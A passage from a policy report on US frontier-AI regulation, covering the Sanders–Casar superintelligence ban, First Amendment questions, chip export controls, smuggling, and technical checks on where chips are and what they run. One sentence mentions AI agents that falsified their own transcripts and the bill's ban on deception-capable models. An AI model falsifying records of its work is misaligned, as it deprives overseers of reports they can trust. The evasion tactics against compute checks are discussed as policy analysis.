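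One of the main arguments against strict limits is that if American companies stop and Chinese ones continue, the United States could lose its lead without making anyone safer. Sanders compares the problem to nuclear arms control and cites Reagan's treaty with Gorbachev, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*. Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, wants an agreement with China on basic inspections and safety standards. Amodei would rely partly on tighter chip controls to preserve the American lead. These replies support a short delay better than an indefinite one, because the American lead would eventually run out. The Sanders–Casar bill would require the government to seek an international ban, but the domestic pause would begin without one.

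Finally, the ban depends on a definition its sponsors have already changed. Their summary of September 3 covered AI that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks. Existing models arguably do that already, so the earlier wording could have covered them. By September 23 the definition covered only AI that exceeds human performance across most domains, or that could destroy or disempower humanity, according to the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*. The bill also bans "superintelligence precursor characteristics", including the ability to deceive humans. The agents that falsified their own transcripts in July had that ability, so a literal reading could outlaw models that companies already use. The department could set precise tests, but then officials rather than Congress would decide much of what the law means.

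### What the Constitution allows

Congress almost certainly has the power to regulate frontier AI as interstate commerce. In *Gonzales v. Raich* (2005), the Supreme Court held that Congress could ban even marijuana grown at home for personal use, because of the effect on the national market. Congress could probably also regulate a model that a company trains and uses only internally.

Whether such laws would violate the First Amendment is the harder question. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), an appeals panel held that encryption source code was speech and that the government could not require a licence to publish it. The court later withdrew that opinion, but another appeals court ruled in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that the First Amendment protects source code. The case for protecting model weights is weaker, since nobody reads them to learn what their author thinks. Courts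 have also not settled whether a model's answers are speech. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge in Florida declined to hold, at that early stage of the case, that a chatbot's output is speech.

If courts treat the release of a model as speech, licensing becomes difficult. The Supreme Court held in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965) that a film censor must go to court quickly and prove that the film is unprotected. A 45-day order that no judge can review would be hard to defend under that standard, although the FRONTIER Act's exception for constitutional claims might save it. The open-ended approval power in Sanders and Casar's bill would face the same challenge.

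Restrictions on training may be easier to defend under the First Amendment than restrictions on release. The government could argue that it is regulating the operation of machines, as it does with laboratories, and is not trying to suppress ideas. Developers would answer that limiting the tools of speech also limits speech, and they could cite *Minneapolis Star v. Minnesota* (1983), in which the Supreme Court struck down a special tax on newspapers' paper and ink. The Court has never decided whether the First Amendment protects scientific research itself, as opposed to publishing the results, so a law against publishing an algorithm would be much more vulnerable than a law against running it on 50,000 chips.

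Due process also requires a criminal law to give fair notice of what it forbids. A penalty of twenty years in prison for recklessly building AI that outperforms humans in "most domains" would therefore invite a challenge unless the department first specified the domains and tests. Owners of a destroyed model might also demand compensation under the Fifth Amendment, and the government would reply that it owes nothing for removing a public danger.

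### After the November elections

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026, according to Landes's *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*. From January 2027, when the new Congress meets, Democrats will choose the committee chairs and decide which bills get hearings. Representative Yassamin Ansari of Arizona, an original sponsor of the Sanders–Casar bill, wants a pause, regulation and the superintelligence ban at the top of the agenda from the first day.

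The three bills will lapse when the outgoing Congress ends, so their sponsors will have to introduce them again. They will also need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, and a two-thirds majority in both chambers if Trump vetoes them. In November Trump told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (November 2026). A ban has little chance of becoming law before the next presidential term begins in January 2029.

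The FRONTIER Act has better prospects because Republicans already support it and the companies want one national standard. Democrats can now demand more in return for overriding state laws, such as a lower compute threshold or a power to block training without having to prove an emergency. Voters have given them only an indirect mandate for this. Landes reports that communities passed about 33 of some 45 local measures on data centres, mostly because of concerns about electricity bills, noise and strain on infrastructure.

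## US export controls on AI chips

Since October 2022, companies have needed a US government licence to send the most powerful AI chips to China. No other government measure has restricted access to computing power on this scale. Chip controls take effect before a training run begins and can slow foreign developers whom US officials have no power to inspect. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which writes and enforces the rules, says they limit China's ability to buy or make chips "critical for military advantage". BIS issued the first of these rules almost eight weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so by this report's measure the government acted *before harm*.

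### How the controls work

BIS rates chips by total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of operations a chip can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works on. An H100 performs about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800 (989 × 16). Chips work faster on shorter numbers, and multiplying by the number of bits puts the different speeds on one scale.

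An exporter whose chip exceeds the limits applies to BIS for a licence. For some buyers, BIS applies a "presumption of denial", which means that officials start by assuming they will refuse the licence. It reviews other applications case by case. BIS considers a buyer's ownership as well as its location, so it treats a Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese company as Chinese.

Most of these chips are made in Taiwan, but US export controls still apply to them under the foreign direct product rule. The rule covers goods that a foreign factory makes with American software or machinery, and every advanced chip factory depends on both.

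BIS also keeps an Entity List of companies to which exporters may not supply any item it controls without a licence, usually with a presumption of denial. BIS can quickly add a known offender, but a new company stays off the list until officials notice it.

### Chips designed to fit the limits

The October 2022 rule restricted a chip only if it had a total processing performance (TPP) of at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. The second test was meant to cover chips suited to large clusters. Nvidia responded by slowing the data links on its two best chips and selling the modified versions in China.

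| Nvidia chip | TPP | Link speed (gigabytes per second) | October 2022 rule | October 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Licence | Licence |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | No licence | Licence |
| H100 | about 15,800 | 900 | Licence | Licence |
| H800 | about 15,800 | 400 | No licence | Licence |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | Not yet on sale | No licence until April 2025 |

The H800's slower links turned out to matter little. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported training its V3 model, which drew worldwide attention in the winter of 2024–25, on 2,048 H800s in about two months. Its engineers had rewritten their software to work around the slower links.

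In October 2023, BIS replaced the link test with performance density, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard*. Performance density is TPP divided by the chip's area, and using it stops buyers from combining many small chips that each fall below the limit. Mondaq's *US Government Revises Comprehensive Export Controls On Semiconductors And Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* reports that BIS had also seen Chinese companies getting chips through other countries, so it extended the licence requirement to more than 40 of those countries.

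Nvidia then designed the H20, which had a TPP of 2,368, just under the 2,400 at which restrictions began for a chip of its size. It was a poor chip for training but a good one for running models, because its memory was faster than the H100's. Memory, which TPP doesn't measure, often limits the speed of inference more than arithmetic does, because the chip has to read the model's weights from memory again for every token.

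In December 2024 BIS also restricted high-bandwidth memory and added 140 companies and other organisations to the Entity List, according to *Commerce Department Strengthens Export Controls Through New Interim Rules* (2024).

### Where the AI Diffusion Rule would have allowed large clusters

In January 2025, in its last full week, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which governed where large clusters could be located. According to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*, the rule required a licence for advanced chips worldwide and sorted countries into tiers. Eighteen close allies faced few limits. China and other countries under an American arms embargo could get almost no chips. Most countries fell in between, each with a basic allocation of 790 million TPP (total processing performance) up to 2027, or about 50,000 H100s.

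Companies could exceed these allocations by getting BIS's approval for their data centres and meeting its security standards. An American company with the broadest kind of approval had to keep

- at least 50 percent of its AI computing power in the United States
- at least 75 percent in the United States and the 18 allies together
- no more than 7 percent in any other single country.

A company with a million H100-equivalents could therefore have put up to 70,000 in India, enough for a training run of 10^26 FLOP in about six weeks. The rule would have allowed large training runs in middle-tier countries but kept out the very largest sites. A company would have needed 21 million H100-equivalents in total to build a site the size of Colossus 2, which has 1.475 million, in a middle-tier country.

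The rule also required a licence to export the weights of unpublished models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. The rule was the closest the United States has come to confining frontier development to chosen places, though it did not restrict anyone inside the country.

Countries in the middle tier, which included Israel, Switzerland and Poland, resented their treatment, and Nvidia campaigned against the rule. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would withdraw the rule, two days before companies had to comply, so nobody knows how well it would have worked. BIS formally rescinded the rule in November 2026, along with the control on model weights, five months after using other export powers against Anthropic's models.

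### From the H20 to the H200

In April 2025 the Trump administration told Nvidia that the H20 now needed an export licence, and Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion. The administration reversed the decision in July. In August Nvidia and its competitor AMD agreed to give the government 15 percent of their revenue from sales of such chips to China. By then Chinese regulators were discouraging companies from buying the H20, partly because they suspected it had hidden tracking functions, and Nvidia sold few of them.

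Trump went further in December 2025 and allowed sales of the H200, which has the same TPP as the H100 and almost seven times that of the H20. A rule in January 2026 replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review. The conditions included third-party testing and a limit tied to US sales, and the government would take a 25 percent fee, according to Newsmax's *GOP Rift* (2026).

The House Foreign Affairs Committee published export licensing records on November 19, 2026. Companies had asked to ship 3.4 million Nvidia and AMD chips to China between December 2025 and May 2026, and the Commerce Department approved 879,000, according to The Straits Times' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China*. Tencent was to get 150,000, Alibaba 75,000, Baidu 43,000 and the carmaker BYD 4,000. All four are on the Pentagon's list of companies it links to the Chinese military and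 together account for 31 percent of the approved chips.

If used for training, 879,000 such chips could carry out about 30 runs of 10^26 FLOP at once, each lasting 100 days. But hardly any of them seem to have arrived. None had arrived by May, and in July the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told the committee that shipments had begun but that there had been very few, according to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China*. Nvidia has since stopped shipping H200s to China. Part of the resistance to the shipments came from the Chinese government. Reuters reported in January that Chinese customs officials had told agents the H200 was not permitted.

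The small number of deliveries makes the policy look stricter than it was. Khaleej Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave feedback to US* (2026) reports that Nvidia showed the proposed licence conditions to Alibaba and ByteDance, which suggested edits, and then passed their position to American officials. The Commerce Department replied that agencies have long discussed conditions with applicants. That is a reasonable defence of consulting Nvidia, the applicant, but a weaker one of consulting buyers on a Pentagon list. A Chinese university with close military ties also bought H200s in October, although it was on the Entity List.

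### Renting restricted chips abroad

A Chinese company that could not buy restricted chips could still rent them. The chips stayed in a data centre, in Malaysia for example, and the customer sent its code and data over the internet. The October 2023 rule barred exports to other countries "for an entity" headquartered in China, but did not mention renting. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of AI chips, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). According to MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*, Senator Maria Cantwell cited reports that Alibaba and ByteDance had trained models on Nvidia chips in foreign data centres.

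BIS closed most of this gap on November 19, 2026. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that a data centre anywhere in the world will give Chinese-owned companies access to more than 12 million TPP. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the requirement also applies to chips already in place if their owner starts renting them to such customers. The same limit applies to companies from Russia, Iran and other embargoed countries.

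Twelve million TPP is about 750 H100s. At the rate assumed earlier, they could do the following amount of training:

- 750 × (4 × 10^14) = 3 × 10^17 FLOP per second
- 3 × 10^17 × 31.5 million seconds in a year ≈ 10^25 FLOP

A customer just under the limit would need a year of training to reach the European Union's threshold and more than ten years to reach 10^26 FLOP. The limit tightly restricts training, but a data centre with 750 chips could still serve many users of a finished model.

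The limit applies to a single data centre, or to several that their operators have networked to work as one. A developer might therefore rent a few hundred chips from each of many unconnected providers. Training one model across them would be slow with current methods, though the long-distance techniques Ansari describes could make it easier.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products or videos for users. That exemption could be hard to police, because chips used to rank videos can later be used to train a language model. Data centres already serving Chinese customers above the limit have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a licence. They must also find out who ultimately owns their customers, which gives the government a way to learn about large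 training projects abroad.

Chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence as well, because BIS considers the risk of diversion there higher than normal. American companies are exempt if their suppliers report the shipments.

The rule may not survive in court because, like the order against Anthropic's models, it contradicts earlier advice on remote use from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). BIS had backed the House's Remote Access Security Act, as WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out, but now maintains that the 2023 rule already barred remote rentals. Data centres that relied on the earlier advice have good reason to object. BIS may also have had doubts about the rule, since its *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) attributes the writing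 of the rule to the Treasury and the National Security Council.

### Smuggling and the enforcement agency

Smugglers typically buy chips through companies outside China and lie about who will use them. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025), a report for the Center for a New American Security, used reported cases and other indirect evidence to estimate that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled into China in 2024. The range is wide because successful smuggling leaves no official record. The median estimate was 140,000 chips, enough to carry out almost five training runs of 10^26 FLOP at once.

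Under the Trump administration, prosecutors have charged 17 people in six investigations with smuggling chips worth billions of dollars, according to a joint statement by the Department of Justice (2026) and the Commerce Department. One case involved at least $160 million of H100s and H200s, according to TechRadar's *DoJ takes down sophisticated network smuggling $160m worth of AI chips* (2025). At the H100's release price, that is about 4,700 chips, or 3 percent of the median estimate of chips smuggled in 2024. The two departments also say that penalties in all export cases are eighteen times as high as under Biden. However, they were defending their record, and the size of fines is weak evidence of how many chips are smuggled.

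BIS is small for an agency that has to enforce chip controls. In fiscal 2025 it had a budget of about $191 million and fewer than 600 employees, who also handle exports of machine tools, chemicals, aircraft parts and many other goods. One officer covered all of Southeast Asia and Australia. Congress raised the budget to $235 million for 2026, roughly the price of 6,900 H100 chips at release.

The case of Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company, shows how slow enforcement can be. NextShark's *U.S. blacklists Megaspeed, the Nvidia chip buyer in the Huang scandal* reports that the company bought about $4.6 billion of Nvidia equipment, a figure from Bloomberg's review of trade records, and rented much of it to Alibaba. BIS began investigating in 2024 whether Megaspeed had diverted chips to China, and asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025. In June, Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed,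 and American and Singaporean officials inspected Megaspeed's premises.

BIS put Megaspeed on the Entity List on November 23, 2026, seventeen months after the inspection. It listed six other firms at the same time, including a Singapore unit of Alibaba. These were its first additions to the list since October 2025, according to The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026). Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and prosecutors have charged nobody at the company. Alibaba calls the listing of its unit a mistake.

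The investigation may have taken so long because the evidence was weak. Renting to Chinese customers appeared to be legal at the time, so investigators had to show that chips had physically moved. But adding a company to the Entity List requires only a significant risk of diversion, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Treasury had wanted Megaspeed on the list for months. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), the New York Times found that BIS agents passed the case to the Justice Department in late 2025, after Nvidia's lawyers had contacted them. A Commerce spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure. House Democrats are investigating whether Nvidia influenced the case.

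### Effects on Chinese AI

Chinese developers have much less computing power than American ones. In Epoch AI's early 2025 survey of large AI supercomputers, which covered only a fraction of the world's machines, the United States had about 75 percent of the capacity and China had 15 percent. The largest American sites have grown much larger since then. Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia is about an eighteenth the size of xAI's Colossus 2.

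If algorithms keep improving sixfold a year, a developer with *k* times less compute can match today's best model after ln *k* ÷ ln 6 years, provided it learns of the improvements immediately:

- with 3 times less compute, after about 7 months
- with 5 times less, after about 11 months
- with 10 times less, after about 15 months

Epoch AI finds that the best Chinese models have trailed the best American ones by about seven months on average since 2023, and they were still some months behind in late 2026. That lag is shorter than the eleven months that a fivefold gap in compute would suggest. But the calculation is crude, and rival companies share the American total, so none of them has five times China's compute. The controls also don't explain the whole gap, since American companies have much more money to spend on chips.

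Chip controls also can't keep China from training models as large as those American companies release today. The site in Inner Mongolia could train most of Anthropic's 2026 models within weeks. The chip shortage probably hurts Chinese developers more in research, where they run thousands of experiments to find better methods, and in serving customers.

#### The dispute over distillation

Chinese developers may also be catching up through distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers and often its reasoning. This needs far less computing power than discovering the same abilities by trial and error, and the stronger model generates its answers on its American developer's chips.

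In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of extracting more than 16 million exchanges from Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In September three US security agencies accused six companies of "industrial-scale" distillation, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (September 2026). Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, although OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict using it to build competitors.

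People disagree about how much distillation explains Chinese progress in AI. *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (November 2026) reports that an American official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Chinese officials reportedly defended it as a standard technique. DeepSeek's published work on efficient training supports the view that distillation is only part of the explanation. American companies also have an interest in blaming copying rather than crediting their rivals' engineering.

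If the official is right, chip controls have to be combined with limits on access to models. A developer that depends on distillation needs a stronger model to learn from, so distillation may keep it close behind the leader without helping it overtake.

#### Time gained and substitutes encouraged

Supporters argue that the controls have delayed China's progress in AI. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the embargo on advanced chips, not money. Sellers applied for licences to ship 3.4 million chips in six months, which strongly suggests that Chinese buyers were not satisfied with domestic ones, even if some inflated their requests because they expected to get only part of them. Other export controls cause or worsen Huawei's lack of advanced memory and lithography machines, which limits how quickly it can replace the restricted chips.

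Opponents reply that the controls created a protected market for Huawei. Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), an opinion piece by a former congressman, puts Huawei's AI chip shipments in China at 572,000 in the first half of 2026, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier. He compares the controls to a 1998 law he voted for, which put communications satellites under the same export rules as missiles. Foreign manufacturers responded by building satellites without American parts, and American companies lost business.

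The comparison works better for other countries than for China. A data-centre company in Brazil or Indonesia that can't rely on American licences has a reason to consider Huawei. But Beijing wanted its own chip industry long before 2022, and it discouraged purchases of the H20 and H200 when Washington was willing to allow their sale. Selling China more chips would probably not have ended that effort, and it would have given Chinese developers more computing power in the meantime.

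The evidence fits a delay of months better than either side's larger claims. Washington's reversals have also weakened the policy. Chinese companies had more reason to replace Nvidia after each new restriction and could stock up whenever Washington delayed or relaxed the rules.

### The chip provisions in the defence bill

Congress is close to taking some of these decisions away from the president. Negotiators have agreed to add three bills to the annual defence authorisation act, which Congress has passed every year for decades. Senator Tim Scott, the last committee chairman whose consent they needed, gave it on December 3, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*.

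The AI OVERWATCH Act began as a bill to let Congress review chip sales as it reviews arms sales. The Commerce Department would have had to notify committees 30 days before approving certain licences, and Congress could have blocked those licences by joint resolution (Kasanmascheff, 2026, *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*). A House committee approved that version by 42 votes to 2 in January. Eastland reports that the current version would ban sales to China of chips at the level of Nvidia's Blackwell, one generation beyond the H200, for at least 18 months. Lau and colleagues described the ban in a November draft as permanent. The bill would also restrict Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips, which would give the November rule a stronger legal basis.

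The MATCH Act concerns the machines that make chips. American officials would first negotiate with allies such as the Netherlands and Japan, and the administration would then have to impose the controls on foreign companies itself. This could hurt ASML, which gets about 20 percent of its revenue from China. Negotiators softened one provision, so companies would need American permission to service restricted machines already in China instead of being banned from doing so. The act is potentially the most important of the bills, because machines determine how many chips China can make for years, while a shipment of chips becomes outdated. It is also the most likely to alienate the allies whose cooperation the controls depend on.

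The third bill, the Chip Security Act, would require a way to track exported chips.

Nvidia helped defeat a similar measure in 2025, with White House support. This time the House leaders of both parties have backed chip restrictions, and Nvidia has lost allies over its handling of Megaspeed. Trump supports keeping Blackwell chips from China but has resisted a harder line overall. Mint's *The Nvidia scandal is emboldening China hawks* anticipates a possible confrontation with Congress. As of early December, negotiators had not released the final text, and both chambers still had to vote on it.

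## Technical ways to check where AI chips are and what they run

Officials who license the export of chips to a data centre in Malaysia can't tell from the licence where the chips will be a year later or who will be using them. To find out, they need verification, which means checking that a company or country is following a rule, using evidence it can't easily falsify. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), sorts the checks by whether they establish a chip's location, its user or its use. Officials can learn something about a chip's location remotely, but to learn about its use they need access to the data centre and sometimes to the model itself.

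### Images, electricity and sales records

Satellite images and building permits already let outsiders such as Epoch AI find large data centres. Chips turn almost all their electricity into heat, which shows up in infrared images and, Ansari notes, can reveal an undeclared site.

Electricity use is a rough measure of computing. By the earlier arithmetic, a training run of 10^26 FLOP on 29,000 H100s uses close to 900,000 kilowatt-hours a day. Training BLOOM, an open language model from 2022, used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, roughly as much as 120 American homes. A regulator with access to meter readings would almost certainly notice the frontier run but would probably never notice BLOOM. Meter readings also can't be used to tell AI training from climate simulation. According to Ansari, no published study measures how often power data would lead to false alarms.

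Sales records show where chips were supposed to go. CNAS (2025) proposed that exporters notify BIS, the export-control agency, whenever a controlled chip leaves the country, moves to another one or changes owner. Without such a register, investigators have to piece the routes together. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit trade, traced chips to China through university purchases, shipments via Southeast Asia and layers of company ownership. Records seem to reveal routes much better than volumes. The trades C4ADS identified on regional routes between 2022 and 2025 involved $13.4 million of Nvidia chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. That would buy about 400 H100s, while the median estimate for smuggling in 2024 alone was 140,000 chips.

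American authorities have also hidden tracking devices in some shipments they considered likely to be diverted, according to Reuters reporting quoted in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025). This can expose a particular smuggler but wouldn't be practical for millions of chips.

### Fingerprints in published models

A model's published weights can reveal what type of chip its developer started with. In November 2026 the research group UnemploymentLabs, led by the former OpenAI researcher Will DePue, examined six models that DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group had released since April. All six carried traces of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which require a licence to export to China.

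Training begins with random weights. A standard program generates them from a starting number, called a seed, and divides the work among the chip's processor cores, so the same seed puts the random weights in different places on chips with different numbers of cores. Nvidia's Hopper chips, which include the H100, have 132 of these cores and its Blackwell chips have 148 or 152, according to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers allege DeepSeek, Kimi, and other Chinese AI models were trained*. Training changes most of the weights, but a few keep their starting values, such as those for words that never occurred in the training data. The researchers looked for the seed and core count that would reproduce those values.

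On a real B300, a Blackwell chip, the researchers exactly reproduced 445 of 469 selected rows of weights from DeepSeek-V4-Flash. On an H100 they reproduced none. For DeepSeek's older V3 model, the H100 reproduced all 57,344 surviving values and the B300 failed, according to the Russian news report *В китайских ИИ-моделях нашли отпечатки запрещённых Nvidia Blackwell* (2026). The method was also right about all 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware, according to Financial Express' *Nvidia’s export-restricted chips, China’s AI rise*. That is a good record for a new test, but with only 24 models, the error rate could still be as high as 12 percent at the usual 95 percent confidence level.

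The Vanguard USA's *Study Links Six Chinese AI Models to Nvidia Blackwell Chips* quotes the researchers as writing that the findings "do not establish where the chips were located". Renting chips in Malaysia, which appeared to be legal at the time, would leave the same trace as smuggling them into Shenzhen. The fingerprint also shows only which chip generated the model's random starting weights, so it is evidence, but not proof, that Blackwell chips did the training. The method works only on open-weight models, and now that it is public, a developer could defeat it by generating the starting weights on an older chip.

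### Identity checks on cloud customers

Cloud companies already record which chips a customer rents, for how long, and how the chips are linked, because they need this for billing. Ansari thinks regulators could use these records today. A "know your customer" rule, modelled on banking law, would require companies to also record the customer's real owners, key staff and stated purpose.

Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed that cloud companies add up each customer's chip-hours, without looking at anyone's code, and raise a warning at set fractions of a legal threshold. A run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 70 million chip-hours on H100s, so if that were the threshold, a first warning at 10 percent would come at 7 million.

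A customer who divided the run among eleven providers would stay below that warning at each one. The customer can train for nine days with one provider, copy the weights to the next and continue there, which requires no new method of long-distance training. Criminals similarly split large deposits into small ones, and banks counter this by reporting to a central authority that can add them up. Cloud companies have no such authority to report to, and these checks don't cover companies that train on their own chips.

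### Locating a chip by signal delay

No signal travels faster than light, so the time a chip takes to reply to a message limits how far away it can be. A check, often called a ping, has four steps:

1. A server at a known location sends the chip a random number.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key that its manufacturer built into it, and sends the result back.
3. The server confirms the signature, which shows that the reply came from that chip and not from another one nearby.
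4. The server converts the delay into a maximum distance.

Light travels through glass fibre at about 200,000 km per second. If a chip's reply reaches a server 10 milliseconds after the server sends a request, the signal has covered at most 2,000 km there and back, so the chip is within 1,000 km of the server. Radio signals travel at about 300,000 km per second, so a cautious regulator would assume a limit of 1,500 km. The Chinese island of Hainan is about 2,000 km from Singapore, so a chip that replies to a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds can't be in Hainan, whichever kind of link it uses.

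The method can rule out places but can't give an address. Cables take detours and network equipment adds delay, so a chip often seems farther away than it is. Hanoi is little more than 100 km from the Chinese border, so a reply would have to reach a server there within about one millisecond to rule out China. Using several servers in different directions narrows down the area where the chip could be.

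IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* points out that the method is harder to fool than GPS, because a smuggler can delay a reply but cannot make it arrive sooner. GPS signals also don't penetrate the walls of a data centre, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. The method's weak point is the chip's secret key. Someone who extracted the key from a smuggled chip could install it in a machine near the server, and that machine would reply in the chip's place. A smuggler could also keep the chip off the internet. The lack of a reply would be suspicious, but an inspector would have to check in person.

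A network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years, according to the IAPS estimate that Ansari cites. *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, is more cautious. It finds that the best method available is to use pings and follow up leads with physical inspections, at a "feasible but non-trivial" cost. But it also finds that pings have serious shortcomings that policymakers have paid too little attention to. Following up leads could easily become the bottleneck. If a million exported chips reported daily and one in a thousand failed to reply for an innocent reason, such as a broken cable, BIS would have up to a thousand leads a day, and it recently had one officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australia.

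Another approach is to have machines sold together regularly confirm that they are still near one another, so a smuggler would have to move the whole group, as an engineer explains in Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips*. This check would expose the theft of a few servers from a large site, but not the removal of the entire site.

### The Chip Security Act

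Congress may soon require location checks on exported chips. Negotiators have agreed to add the Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, and two other chip bills to the annual defence bill. According to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*, the Act would also require chip makers to share credible information about diversion and require the Commerce Department to study further safeguards.

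The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 gives the department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on advanced chips sent abroad. The mechanism must help officials verify whether someone has illegally diverted the chip. It can consist of pings, inspections or statements from companies, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The law could therefore be strong or weak depending on which the department chooses, because a smuggler who lies to a seller would also lie in a signed statement.

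The text also calls for "periodic" inspections, which give operators time to hide evidence if they can predict the date. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, argues that inspections should be random or at very short notice, as in nuclear inspection. Rehman has no legal training, but the point is sound, and the department could fix this in its rules.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March. But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says Nvidia's representatives responded "yeah, of course we can do this" in technical discussions. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not confirm the account. Foster's version is easy to believe, though, because the company had already demonstrated such a feature privately in 2025, according to TRT World's *Nvidia developing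 chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling*.

The act would let officials locate a diverted chip but not switch it off. Foster plans to introduce a stricter bill next year that would require advanced chips to have an operating licence and verify it before going online, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026).

Smuggling prompted the Chip Security Act. Smuggling breaches the export controls, but it is not itself the military or other damage they are meant to prevent, so by the measure used here Congress would still be acting *before harm*.

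### Nvidia's location requirements

Without waiting for the law, Nvidia reportedly began in early November 2026 to require cloud companies in Southeast Asia to join its Fleet Intelligence programme if they wanted to become official partners. The programme's software monitors chips' condition and estimates their location from signal delays. On November 30, Nvidia extended the requirement to all "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States. The programme covers more than 100,000 chips so far, and Nvidia also checks some sites in person, according to Business Standard's *Nvidia tightens AI chip export controls a day before Huang's testimony*.

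The customer installs the software, and Nvidia does not automatically receive the location data. Nvidia has not disclosed any penalty for a customer that refuses, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. A cloud company can use Fleet Intelligence to prove to BIS that its chips are where they should be, but dishonest companies have many ways to avoid it. CSET recommends that a certified outside party run the servers, because a chip seller has a conflict of interest when it checks on its buyers. CSET also recommends making a single body responsible for knowing where each chip belongs, even after several resales.

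### Telling training from inference

A chip can be in a permitted location and still be used for prohibited work. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company had studied Megaspeed's chips and "counted every one". Even if the count was right, it couldn't show what Megaspeed's customers, including Alibaba, were doing with the chips. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* makes this objection to location tracking in general. A chip in Singapore may serve an American company or help an intermediary train a model for China, and its location is the same in both cases.

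Power and network measurements give some indication of what chips are running. During training, thousands of chips calculate in step, pause to exchange results and start again, so their power use rises and falls regularly and heavy traffic crosses the whole cluster. During inference, small groups of chips answer separate requests, and their activity follows customers' working hours. Software trained on such measurements has identified AI training with 95 percent accuracy across ten types of model, but the data centre operators were not trying to hide anything.

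That accuracy is less useful than it sounds when training runs are rare. Suppose that 100 of a cloud company's 10,000 jobs are training runs, and the software is right 95 percent of the time about both training and other work:

- it flags 95 training runs and misses 5
- it also flags 5 percent of the other 9,900 jobs, which is 495
- of the 590 jobs it flags, about one in six is a training run

So a flag is a reason to ask questions, not proof. Reinforcement learning is even harder to distinguish from inference, because a model spends much of this training generating answers. A developer could also add delays or dummy calculations to disguise the rhythm of training. Ansari reports that nobody has systematically tested the software against such tricks.

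### Re-running part of a training run

Regulators can get much stronger evidence if the developer regularly saves the model's weights during training and records which data it used between saves. The developer also gives the regulator a hash of each saved file, a short code that reveals nothing about the contents but would change if anyone altered them. After training, inspectors choose some segments of the run at random, load the weights saved at the start of each one, train on the recorded data and check whether they get the next saved weights.

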